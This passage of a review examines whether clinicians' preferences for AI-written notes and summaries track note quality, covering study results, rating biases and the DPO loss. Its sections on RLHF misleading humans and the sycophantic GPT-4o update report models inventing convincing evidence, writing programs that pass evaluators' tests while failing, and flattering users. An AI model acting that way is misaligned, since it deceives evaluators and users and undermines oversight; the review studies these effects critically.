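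Van Veen and colleagues asked physicians to compare summaries on completeness, correctness and conciseness, with questions such as which summary contained less false information. The answers give a preference on each of the three qualities, but no score for either summary on its own. The researchers did count errors separately. GPT-4 invented information in 5% of summaries and the experts in 12%, and GPT-4 also misread ambiguous text and got facts wrong less often. These counts favor GPT-4, as the preferences do. The two sets of summaries were about equally long, so length doesn't explain the result.

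Their estimates of harm are less independent than the error counts. The team took the pairs in which physicians had already found one summary less complete or less correct, told the reviewers which one it was, and asked what harm might follow from using it. The answers favoured GPT-4 (possible harm in 16% of cases, compared with 22% for the experts), but the earlier preferences determined which summary could be counted as harmful. The team also left out summaries of doctor-patient conversations, the task most like an ambient scribe's, because reading so many transcripts would have been too laborious. The physicians who preferred GPT-4 were therefore comparing texts that averaged between 14 and 47 tokens, which they could check in a minute, whereas a full clinical note gives a reader many more chances to miss something.

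In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), the preference and the scores agree in direction but not in size. The study compared "one-liners", the single sentences that emergency physicians use to open the history of a patient's illness. For 99 patients, a reviewer compared the original physician's sentence with one by GPT-4o, rated both, and chose a favourite. GPT-4o won 50 times and the physician 38 times, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, GPT-4o's win rate was 56.8%, with a confidence interval (46.4% to 66.7%) that includes 50%.

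The ratings were much more decisive:

| Rating, 1 to 5 | GPT-4o | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Clinical utility | 3.88 | 3.21 |

GPT-4o's sentences scored an average of 0.63 points higher than the physicians' across the three ratings. The published standard error implies that the gap between the two sentences had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points across patients. If the gaps followed a bell curve and reviewers always chose the sentence they had rated higher, GPT-4o would have won about 68% of the comparisons, but it won 57%. Either a few very bad sentences by physicians lowered their average, or reviewers valued something the three ratings left out. The reviewers' written comments give some support to the second explanation, since they credited the physicians with more nuance about the patient's situation.

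The ratings probably overstate GPT-4o's quality, however. The reviewers could check the sentences only against the information GPT-4o had been given, which was the patient's complaint, age, sex and records from an earlier hospital stay. The physician had met the patient, so a true detail from the new visit could look invented. That could have lowered the physician's scores for accuracy, where GPT-4o had its largest lead. No study had validated the rating scale, and only one reviewer rated each pair.

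A study at a Dutch hospital found the reverse, a difference in overall judgment but not in score. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2025), clinicians blindly scored 292 pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the AI and the physician summaries. But both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%, and they rejected nine of the AI summaries.

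Trust differs from preference, though both are judgments of the whole document. The AI summaries had scored lower on completeness and higher on conciseness, and the total score let one offset the other. The reviewers evidently didn't treat the two as interchangeable when they decided what to trust. Their overall judgment may have been a better guide than the total score, because a doctor who takes over a patient can tolerate a long summary more easily than a missing diagnosis. In Suki's result, by contrast, the AI notes were longer and more thorough.

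Patients have expressed preferences too. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026), 275 Australians strongly preferred an AI-written summary of a consultation to a clinician's for quality, empathy and usefulness. However, "quality" was their own impression, and they compared only one pair of summaries, so the result may reflect those two summaries more than a general difference between AI and clinicians.

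### Ophthalmologists choose between answers

Two larger studies collected both preferences and scores, but for answers to clinical questions rather than for notes. The answers contain advice, so raters assess medical reasoning as well as writing, and they have no recorded visit to check the text against.

Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, tested AMIE, Google's medical conversation system, on 100 eye cases. Five ophthalmologists wrote the cases, each with a reference answer. A resident, a fellow and a consultant each compared AMIE's answer with the reference answer for every case. They chose AMIE's answer in 52.7% of the 300 comparisons, a split that could easily be due to chance.

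Preferences varied widely with the raters' experience. Residents chose AMIE in 67% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and consultants in 36%. Using only consultants instead of only residents would have changed the result from a clear win for AMIE to a clear win for the human authors.

The scores, by contrast, favoured AMIE on every item:

| Item and rating | AMIE | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses "very appropriate" | 65.7% | 44.7% |
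| Includes the probable diagnosis | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Investigations appropriate and complete | 88.7% | 56.0% |
| Treatments appropriate and complete | 82.3% | 54.0% |
| Management plan at least "appropriate" | 84.7% | 74.4% |

This rubric is too weak a standard to show that the ophthalmologists failed to recognize the better answers. Its items on investigations and treatments give full marks only for a "comprehensive" set, with no penalty for ordering too much. AMIE's instructions asked for lists of diagnoses, investigations and treatments, while the human authors could write in any form. Several raters complained afterwards about too many tests and treatments and asked for more focus on the most likely diagnosis. A consultant who preferred the short human answer may have been right for reasons the rubric could not capture. Sevgi and colleagues do not report the scores by seniority in the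 text, so readers cannot check whether the consultants also scored the human answers higher.

The blinding was probably weak as well. Before comparing the two answers to a case, the raters had worked through the same case with AMIE's help and read its answer in bullet points. The comparison used a prose rewrite of that answer, which raters could have recognized. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

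### Thousands of votes with scores attached

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used far more data. On a platform called MOOVE, more than 736 clinicians compared answers by 13 language models and rated the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A score of −1 or below means a clinically meaningful failure. The researchers conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety.

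For 5,168 comparisons, they could check each vote against the same clinician's scores for the two answers:

| The preferred answer scored | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| The same | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Lower | 2.1% | 4.0% |

The team stresses that the preferred answer was no better on accuracy in 39% of votes. But in nearly all of those votes, the two answers had the same accuracy score, which is common on a five-point scale and leaves the clinician to choose on other grounds. When the accuracy scores differed, the preferred answer had the higher one 97% of the time, and the equivalent figure for harmlessness was 93%. This suggests that clinicians rarely prefer an answer they consider less accurate. However, an error they missed would distort both their vote and their score. The near-perfect agreement may also be partly due to people's wish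 to be consistent.

The case against preferences is stronger when whole models are ranked. The most preferred model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the 12 models in the main results table, the correlation between preference strength and failures on harmlessness is only about −0.06, so a hospital couldn't have used the ranking to find a safer model. (The team reports −0.61 for what appears to be the same comparison, but the figures in the table don't produce that value.) However, the models answered different mixes of questions, so a better model could have failed more often because its questions were harder. Some models, for example, had to interpret electrocardiograms, a task on which 87% of answers failed on accuracy.

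Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from different groups of features. Surface features predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. But the "surface" group included the clinicians' ratings of completeness along with clarity and length. Completeness would count as part of quality under PDQI-9, so this comparison can't show that presentation mattered more than substance.

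### Checklists built from what clinicians like

*From Feedback to Checklists*, a study by Abridge, tested whether a checklist could predict the preferences of the company's clinical experts. Abridge gave a language model thousands of comments from users of its scribe and had it write yes-or-no questions for judging the assessment and plan. Removing duplicates and questions that a model could not reliably answer left 25. For comparison, a model wrote ten questions without seeing any comments. An LLM judge then applied both checklists to 109 pairs of sections for which the experts had named a favourite.

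The preferred sections scored significantly higher on the 25-question checklist but not on the ten-question one. The ten-question checklist seems more like an ordinary quality form, with questions about a clear diagnosis for each problem, the reasons for it, and a plan for follow-up. This is weak evidence that experts' preferences follow users' complaints more closely than they follow a generic idea of a good note. A significant result on one checklist but not the other doesn't establish that the two differ, and a ten-question score is coarser.

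The text also gives no effect size for the successful result, only a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the score differences were normally distributed, a result that only just reached significance with 109 pairs would mean that the preferred section scored higher in about 58% of them. The true share could be much larger, but it might also be smaller in ordinary use, because requiring two raters to agree excluded the closest calls. Above all, a checklist based on what users like or dislike isn't an independent standard of quality. It will omit any errors that clinicians don't notice and so never complain about.

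*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tied the quality score even more closely to the preference. Canvas Medical, the records company that ran the study, had 20 clinicians pick the best and worst of three to five AI notes for each of 823 cases, then write a weighted list of criteria for that case. An LLM judge scored both notes three times on the clinician's criteria. The team accepted the criteria only if the lowest score for the clinician's best note was higher than the highest score for the worst.

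After that filter, the best notes scored a median of 83 percentage points above the worst. This gap is weak evidence that preference tracks quality, because the team had discarded every rubric that disagreed with its author's preference. Of the 5,797 rubrics clinicians created, 3,060 (53%) passed. Some of the failures may be early drafts that clinicians later fixed, and others may be due to errors by the LLM judge. But experts who had just chosen a best and a worst note often couldn't write criteria that reproduced the choice, even though the study prescribed only two of the criteria, one on completeness and one on not repeating what was already in the chart.

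The clinicians may sometimes have had no real difference to write down. In the companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), one of them described looking for "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the procedure. A win rate counts such choices the same as any others.

The accepted rubrics also show how much clinicians' standards differ. In the later rounds, two clinicians' rubrics for the same case ranked a set of ten notes with a Kendall correlation of 0.38 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, this means the two rubrics ordered about 70% of note pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Preferences that matched one clinician's rubric perfectly would therefore disagree with another's on about 30% of pairs.

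Ratings from everyday use are only weakly related to counted defects. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), LLM judges measured how often 1,446 AI notes left out facts, made unsupported statements or had other faults. The judges did not see the 1-to-5 ratings that clinicians had given the notes. On average, notes had fewer defects at each step up the rating scale, but the correlation was only −0.15. Notes with the top rating still left out about 21% of the facts in the case, and about 6% of their sentences had no support.

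Clinicians gave star ratings to single notes rather than comparing two, and those who left ratings may not be typical. Errors by the LLM judges would weaken the correlation, so the true relationship is probably stronger than −0.15. For the 229 notes in which the user had named a specific defect, the correlation was −0.30. Even so, a clinician's satisfaction with a note was a poor indication of what it had left out.

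### One pair of models, a different win rate for each question

Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, show how much a preference can depend on what the judge has to look for. Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.3 and Med42, a medically specialized model, each wrote discharge summaries for the same 200 hospital admissions. An LLM judge compared each pair of summaries several times, with a different question each time. "Supported" facts are those that appear in the notes the models received.

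| Question to the judge | Llama 3.3 preferred | Med42 preferred | Tie | Med42 win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which leaves out fewer supported facts? | 48 | 98 | 54 | 67% |
| Which adds fewer supported facts? | 159 | 21 | 20 | 12% |
| Which adds fewer unsupported facts? | 135 | 61 | 4 | 31% |
| Which has better clinical quality overall? | 77 | 86 | 37 | 53% |

Omissions and additions are relative to the summary that the patient's physician wrote. The judge had a favourite on both supported omissions and supported additions in 135 admissions, and the two favourites differed in 102 of them (75.6%).

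Much of this reversal follows almost automatically from Med42's summaries containing more facts (11,900 in total, compared with 10,417). A summary that includes more facts tends to leave out less and add more. A supported addition is not necessarily a fault, since it may be a useful fact that the physician skipped. Dua and colleagues present the exercise as exploratory, not as clinical validation, and none of the preferences came from clinicians. Still, a scribe company will favour the scribe with longer notes if it asks raters which note is more complete, and the one with shorter notes if it asks which has less clutter.

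Dua and colleagues also measured, independently of the judge's preferences, how much the supported facts in each summary overlapped with those in the physician's. Llama scored slightly higher than Med42 (0.255 to 0.236, where 1 is complete overlap), although Med42 was slightly ahead on overall preference. As in Suki's study, the two measures gave opposite rankings, and neither lead is large enough to mean much.

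### The results side by side

In three of the studies that compared AI with clinicians, the AI had similar win rates, excluding ties: 54.6% for Suki's notes, 56.8% for the emergency one-liners and 52.7% for AMIE. But the AI's quality scores ranged from slightly below the clinicians' to far above them, so a reader could not have inferred the difference in quality from the win rate alone.

The comparisons below test whether preferences and quality measures agree. None of them compares a model with its version from before preference training, and only the first uses items from an established instrument for clinical notes.

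| Study | Design | Preference result | Quality result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* | 97 visits, AI and physician notes, two raters each | AI 54.6% without ties | AI 4.20, physicians 4.25; more hallucinations in AI notes | Opposite overall, same direction within specialties |
| Van Veen and colleagues | 300 short clinical texts, AI and expert summaries | AI 65% without ties | Fewer invented facts in AI summaries | Same direction, but no separate quality score |
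| Golchini and colleagues | 99 emergency one-liners, one reviewer each | AI 56.8% without ties | AI ahead by 0.63 points out of 5 | Same direction, much clearer in the scores |
| *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* | 292 pairs of discharge summaries | Trust only: AI 85.3%, physicians 95.5% | Equal median totals | Lower trust in AI despite equal scores |
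| Sevgi and colleagues | 100 eye cases, three raters each | AI 52.7%; consultants 36%, residents 67% | AI ahead on all five items | Near-tie in preference, clear lead in the scores |
| Elhassan and colleagues | 5,168 votes on clinical answers | Each vote compared with the same clinician's scores | Preferred answer more accurate in 61.0% of votes, less accurate in 2.1% | Strong for single votes, unclear for whole models |
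| *From Feedback to Checklists* | 109 pairs of note sections | In-house experts' choices | Preferred sections higher on a checklist built from user feedback, not on a generic one | Partial |
| Shah and colleagues | 823 cases, best and worst AI note | Clinicians' choices | 53% of the clinicians' rubrics reproduced their choices | Built in for the accepted rubrics |
| *Objectify, Don't Delete* | 1,446 AI notes in use | Star ratings | Slightly fewer defects in higher-rated notes (correlation −0.15) | Same direction, weak |
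| Dua and colleagues | 200 admissions, two models, LLM judge | Med42 53% without ties | Overlap with physicians' facts: Med42 0.236, Llama 0.255 | Opposite, but both nearly tied |

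## Why a preferred note need not be the better note

A clinician who chooses between two drafts has to weigh their strengths and weaknesses against each other, and so does an instrument that adds up item scores. A simple model describes both:

log-odds of preferring A to B = sum of w × (difference in each quality) + sum of v × (difference in each other feature)

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of preferring A, and log-odds of 0.5 to about 62%. The qualities are things a good note should have, such as accuracy and organization. The other features, such as length, may influence the choice but are not qualities. The weights w and v measure how much each difference affects the rater's choice. The style correction by Li and colleagues has this form, but with one overall strength per chatbot in place of the separate qualities. An instrument's total is also a weighted sum, but it leaves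 out the other features and gives the qualities fixed, usually equal, weights.

Suppose note A scores one point higher than note B for organization and one point lower for accuracy. If the two criteria have equal weight, the notes' total scores are tied. A clinician who gives organization a weight of 0.8 and accuracy a weight of 0.3 has log-odds of 0.5 of preferring A, and so prefers it 62% of the time. If A is also shorter, and that adds 0.4 to the log-odds, the clinician prefers A 71% of the time.

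Clinicians' votes can therefore diverge from the instrument's totals because clinicians weight the qualities differently, respond to features the instrument isn't meant to measure, or can't see some of the differences in quality. Noise can also make them diverge. The cause matters because a hospital should probably defer to how clinicians weight the qualities, but not to judgments that rest on something they overlooked.

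### Different weights

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how much different kinds of error affect people's overall ratings of everyday writing. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors, and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt, lowered it much less.

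The estimated weight on accuracy reflects both how much people mind an error and how often they notice it, so a small weight isn't necessarily evidence that they care little about accuracy. A clinician might notice only a quarter of errors, choose the accurate note 77% of the time after noticing an error in the other one (a weight of 1.2), and otherwise pick at random. This clinician would choose the accurate note in 57% of comparisons, as would one who notices every error but barely minds (a weight of 0.27).

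The crowdworkers' data show signs of this problem. They agreed least about factual errors (0.64 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94). They also reported more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different prompt, although the mismatch did not affect whether the statements were true. *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly found that evaluators preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately made LLM judges better at assessing accuracy but did not significantly improve the evaluations of its crowdworkers. This suggests that people missed the errors, because a separate accuracy score should have helped if they had noticed them and merely given them little weight.

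An evaluator can test whether different weights explain a disagreement between clinicians' votes and the notes' total scores by asking the same clinicians to vote and to score each quality, then estimating the weights that best predict their votes. If totals calculated with those weights agree with the votes, different weights are enough to explain the disagreement. Suki's comparison is well suited to this test because its AI notes scored higher on thoroughness but lower on succinctness, so changing the weights could reverse which notes have the higher total.

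Two problems make the estimate less reliable than it sounds. First, qualities and features that usually occur together are hard to separate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) estimated the effects of 24 features on 15,000 preference judgments, and even with that much data, its separate estimates for explicit and implicit agreement with the user may be unreliable. Thoroughness and length would be similarly hard to separate in a few hundred comparisons of notes. Second, the weights may depend on how the evaluator asks for judgments. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings of the same answers were sometimes inconsistent, apparently for systematic reasons. People who rated a bad answer on its own typically named one thing wrong with it, while people who ranked two answers analysed the differences in more detail.

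### Length, format and confident tone

Length strongly predicts what people reward. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of people's ratings of AI responses, responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, even after controlling for the prompt, the model and the answer's position. Lists and headings added 1.93 points. The survey of participants' priorities did not include length.

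That association may arise because raters reward informativeness rather than length for its own sake, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out. Length is even harder to classify as bias or quality in a clinical note. PDQI-9 has one item for thoroughness and another for succinctness, so extra words can raise one score and lower the other. A length-controlled win rate removes the whole effect of length, even though only the part that remains after an evaluator has adjusted for both items is separate from note quality.

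Comparing versions of the same text gives cleaner evidence than comparing different texts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: padding, list format, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, their choices had a weak negative correlation with the features (−0.12), while a reward model's choices had a clear positive correlation (0.36).

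The reward model's training data showed these tendencies only mildly. When only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Training seems to have exaggerated some of these tendencies, so a scribe trained on clinicians' votes might use more jargon than those clinicians want. Automated win rates are especially prone to these biases, since the LLM judges in this study chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

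An evaluator could apply the same method to notes by keeping the facts fixed and changing only the layout or the amount of padding. If clinicians' choices change, the feature matters to them independently of the facts. It may still affect the note's quality, for example if bullet points help a colleague find the plan. Statistically adjusting ordinary votes for such features gives weaker evidence because the features may be correlated with quality. For example, Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which corrects votes for tone, acknowledges that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

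Confident tone is more troubling than length because it can affect which errors people notice. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset. The crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, probably because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

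Assertiveness correlated with the overall quality rating at 0.68, though good answers may also sound more assertive. The researchers supplied the expert judgments themselves, so the comparison is not fully independent. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. This is only preliminary evidence about preference training, because the models differed in other ways.

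In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report a similar bias in reward models. They tested five models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Based on a review of similar earlier results, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that human preference data are biased against uncertainty.

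Clinical notes often need to express uncertainty. "Possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" call for different next steps, and a scribe that learned to drop the "possible" would write a note that is easier to read but more dangerous. PDQI-9 has no item for how well a note conveys doubt, so a rater would have to catch the change when scoring accuracy.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model, with a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty was probably the cause. A scribe company that penalized long notes could likewise get shorter notes that are more confident and less accurate.

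Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of existing outputs can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every output. The evaluator has to examine what the retrained model writes and track several features at once. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

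### What the rater cannot see

Suppose draft A lists a penicillin allergy and draft B does not. A clinician without the recording can see that the drafts differ, but not whether B left the allergy out or A made it up. Most would probably choose A, even if the patient had no allergies. A real difference in quality can therefore shift the log-odds toward the worse draft, or leave them unchanged if clinicians don't notice an omission.

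Memory helps the clinician who saw the patient judge the note, but it gets less reliable over a day of visits. LLM judges miss most omissions even when they have the transcript.

Preference training could make matters worse by teaching a model to produce errors that people don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests on it.

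The team used three training rewards. Two came from reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on human judgments of arguments about such passages. The model earned the third, for programming, by passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked programs. Forty-five people then judged the models before and after training, on 250 questions per task.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
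|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After the model was trained on judgments of arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance, even though they were paid more for correct decisions and used the full three minutes. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

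However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The code cut the reading passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. When they gave both models the full passages and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only the Chatbot Arena setting and did not repeat the human evaluation.

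In a statement printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replied that withholding the passage from the reward model was realistic, because people with limited time can't check long sources either.

The critics' results make the experiment weak evidence about preference training in general, but it is more relevant to training on votes by clinicians who have no recording. Like the reward models, those clinicians can't reward accuracy they have no way to check, so their votes depend more on plausibility. A scribe has the whole transcript, so unlike Wen's language model, it doesn't have to guess. But votes cast without the recording do little to favor the true version of a fact over a plausible one.

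An evaluator can test whether unseen errors affected the votes by asking clinicians to vote twice, first from the notes alone and then with the recording and a list of verified errors in each note. If the votes move towards the more accurate note, the clinicians cared about accuracy but lacked the information to judge it. If the votes stay the same, the clinicians evidently give accuracy less weight than other things.

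### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Among other changes, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Tests before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it.

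OpenAI released the update on 25 April because of the positive signals from users. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The users in the trial may have accurately reported what they liked. An agreeable reply is pleasant at the time, but any harm comes later, so a thumbs-up can't reflect it. A scribe could similarly please clinicians by writing up their first impression as if the findings supported it.

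The episode is a good reason to investigate a vague complaint from experts before launch, even when the win rate is high. It was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, and OpenAI gave only an early assessment that the thumbs ratings had contributed. It also does not show that experts' impressions are generally more reliable than users' votes, because companies rarely publish accounts of launches that worried the testers and then went well.

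### Noise

Clinicians also make inconsistent choices for no systematic reason. Preferences may be more consistent than ratings, but they still vary a lot between annotators, according to *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025). *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* used the weights estimated from participants' first ratings to predict which of two answers from the same model they would prefer. The predictions were right for only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs. Some of the unexplained variation is presumably noise, though some may reflect qualities the researchers didn't measure.

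Random noise pulls a win rate towards 50%. It doesn't favour the worse note, but it can reverse the result in a small sample. If clinicians prefer a new scribe 55% of the time, it will still win fewer than half of 100 comparisons about 13% of the time. An evaluator can estimate the noise by showing clinicians some of the pairs again a few weeks later, with the sides swapped. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of noise, but it won't close a gap between preference and quality that comes from weights, irrelevant features or unseen errors.

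### The case for preference as the right target

A developer could accept all of this and still argue that a scribe should be trained to satisfy clinicians' preferences. Clinicians use the scribe, know the patient, sign the note, are responsible for it and lose time when they have to correct it. If they prefer one draft after reading both, an outside rater using a nine-item form needs a good reason to overrule them.

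The total score gives every item equal weight, but none of the validation studies established that a point of succinctness is worth as much as a point of accuracy. The total is another weighted sum, and nobody chose its weights to match the clinical importance of the items.

A vote can also reflect usefulness that no item captures, such as whether the note emphasizes the problem the next doctor should worry about. Some of what evaluators dismiss as style may be part of that usefulness. A textbook chapter published by Manning argues that style is intertwined with information and is itself valuable to people.

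*Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance, offers some evidence that preferences capture more than the absence of errors. The team collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts after screening out factual errors, grammatical errors and large differences in length. It kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. Two out of three people will often agree by chance, so this agreement alone is weak evidence. But a model that reasoned before judging predicted 81.8% of the English preferences, which would be very unlikely if they were arbitrary.

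Four conventional reward models averaged only 52.7% across English and Chinese, so even if clinicians' votes contain this kind of information, training with a conventional reward model may fail to pick it up. Creative writing is also a distant comparison, because the annotators were looking for originality, which is rarely useful in a clinical note.

The argument for preference is convincing where clinicians and the instrument weight the same visible qualities differently, but much weaker where clinicians missed an error. A clinician who picks the note with the wrong dose would probably change their vote if someone pointed out the mistake. A defender of preference should therefore count votes cast after clinicians have learned about the errors. But finding those errors requires an independent check of the notes, which the appeal to preference was supposed to make unnecessary.

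Critics of preference also reply that a note serves readers who did not vote. A hospital could address this by letting nurses, patients and other doctors vote too, and the result might favour AI even more strongly, since the Australians surveyed by Zhou and colleagues much preferred the AI summary they saw. Votes from readers like these would add information about clarity and tone but very little about accuracy, because they rely on the doctor to do the checking that they can't do themselves. In the survey, 88% said they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed AI summaries first, and 63% worried that errors by AI tools could put their health at risk.

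A defender of preference win rates can answer that clinicians already take other readers into account. They reread their own notes at the next visit, hear complaints from colleagues and may have to defend what they wrote in court. An evaluator could test how far this protects other readers by giving the preferred and rejected notes to doctors who have never met the patients, then asking what they would prescribe, what they would avoid and what follow-up is due. If the preferred notes led to answers at least as good as the rejected ones did, the objection about other readers would be much weaker. The studies that collected both preferences and quality scores did not run this test.

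## What preference training has been shown to change in clinical notes

Clinicians' choices affect a note generator only through training, so their effect depends on what the training rewards. Most published experiments on clinical text use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss.

### The DPO loss

Wang and colleagues used this loss to train LLaMA-Clinic. For one pair of notes, it is

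loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

- x is the prompt, here the transcript of the visit with instructions for writing the note.
- y⁺ is the preferred note and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write note y, word for word, from that transcript.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training.
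- β is a constant, often 0.1. A smaller β lets the model move further from the frozen copy.
- σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry model, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Whole notes have tiny probabilities, so their logarithms are easier to work with. Suppose the model initially gives the preferred note a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −118. Its frozen copy gives the same values, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After some training, the preferred note is at −115 and the rejected one at −123. The logarithms of the ratios are now 5 and −5, so the bracket is 10. With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen to −log σ(1), or 0.31.

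Every pair of notes starts training with a loss of 0.69, whether one note lists ten times the correct dose or the two differ only in their bullet points. The loss falls as the preferred note becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and it includes no measure of either note's accuracy.

The loss would also be 0.31 if both notes had become less probable, the preferred one by 5 and the rejected one by 15 on the log scale. The model would then be more likely than before to write some other text that no clinician has compared with anything. This may have caused a failure in an early experiment by Wang and colleagues. Their models soon ranked every training pair correctly, but after the second round, one of the smaller models responded to requests for an assessment and plan with the wrong section or with nothing. Its word overlap with the reference notes fell from 0.49 to 0.09. The team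 suspected overfitting and stabilized training by using a larger model and smaller adjustments.

### How the choice of pairs affects accuracy

The study by Savage and colleagues isolates the effect of DPO fairly well. They started DPO from their best supervised model and reused the same preferred examples, so this stage added only the rejected examples and more training.

One of the tasks was answering medical board exam questions. The preferred answer was the correct one, and the rejected answer was a wrong option from the original exam. Physicians graded the models' answers against the key, and DPO raised accuracy from 28% to 36% for Llama 3 and from 33% to 40% for Mistral 2. Preference training can therefore improve correctness when the preferred answers are the correct ones.

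Summaries of discharge notes have no answer key, so GPT-4 both wrote the preferred examples and graded the results. Mistral 2's average rating rose from 3.93 out of 5 to 3.98 with supervised fine-tuning and 4.08 with DPO, and Llama 3's rose similarly. The gains from DPO on the 300 test notes were statistically significant (p < 0.001) but only about a tenth of a point. We can't tell how much of the gain a physician would have noticed.

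*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the choice of preference pairs matters. Hu and colleagues trained models to write reports on chest X-rays. The usual approach treats the radiologist's report as preferred and the model's own report as rejected. These reports differ in wording as well as findings, so the model can reduce the loss by imitating the radiologist's phrasing. Hu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each radiologist's report in the style of the model's report, using a list of the findings on which the two disagreed. The preferred and rejected reports then differed mainly in their medical content.

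The measure of accuracy was an F1 score, which combines the share of reported abnormalities that are correct with the share of true abnormalities that the report includes. The model scored 0.627 before preference training and 0.654 after training with the rewritten reports. Training with the radiologists' original reports instead led to slightly higher word overlap with the radiologists, but raised the F1 score to only about 0.64, roughly half the gain.

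A simpler version of the method, without the component that lists the disagreements, lowered the F1 score to 0.615, below its starting value. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to rewritten reports that departed from the clinical facts. These differences are small, and the team gives no margins of error. Still, one would expect them from the loss, which rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred text, including its mistakes.

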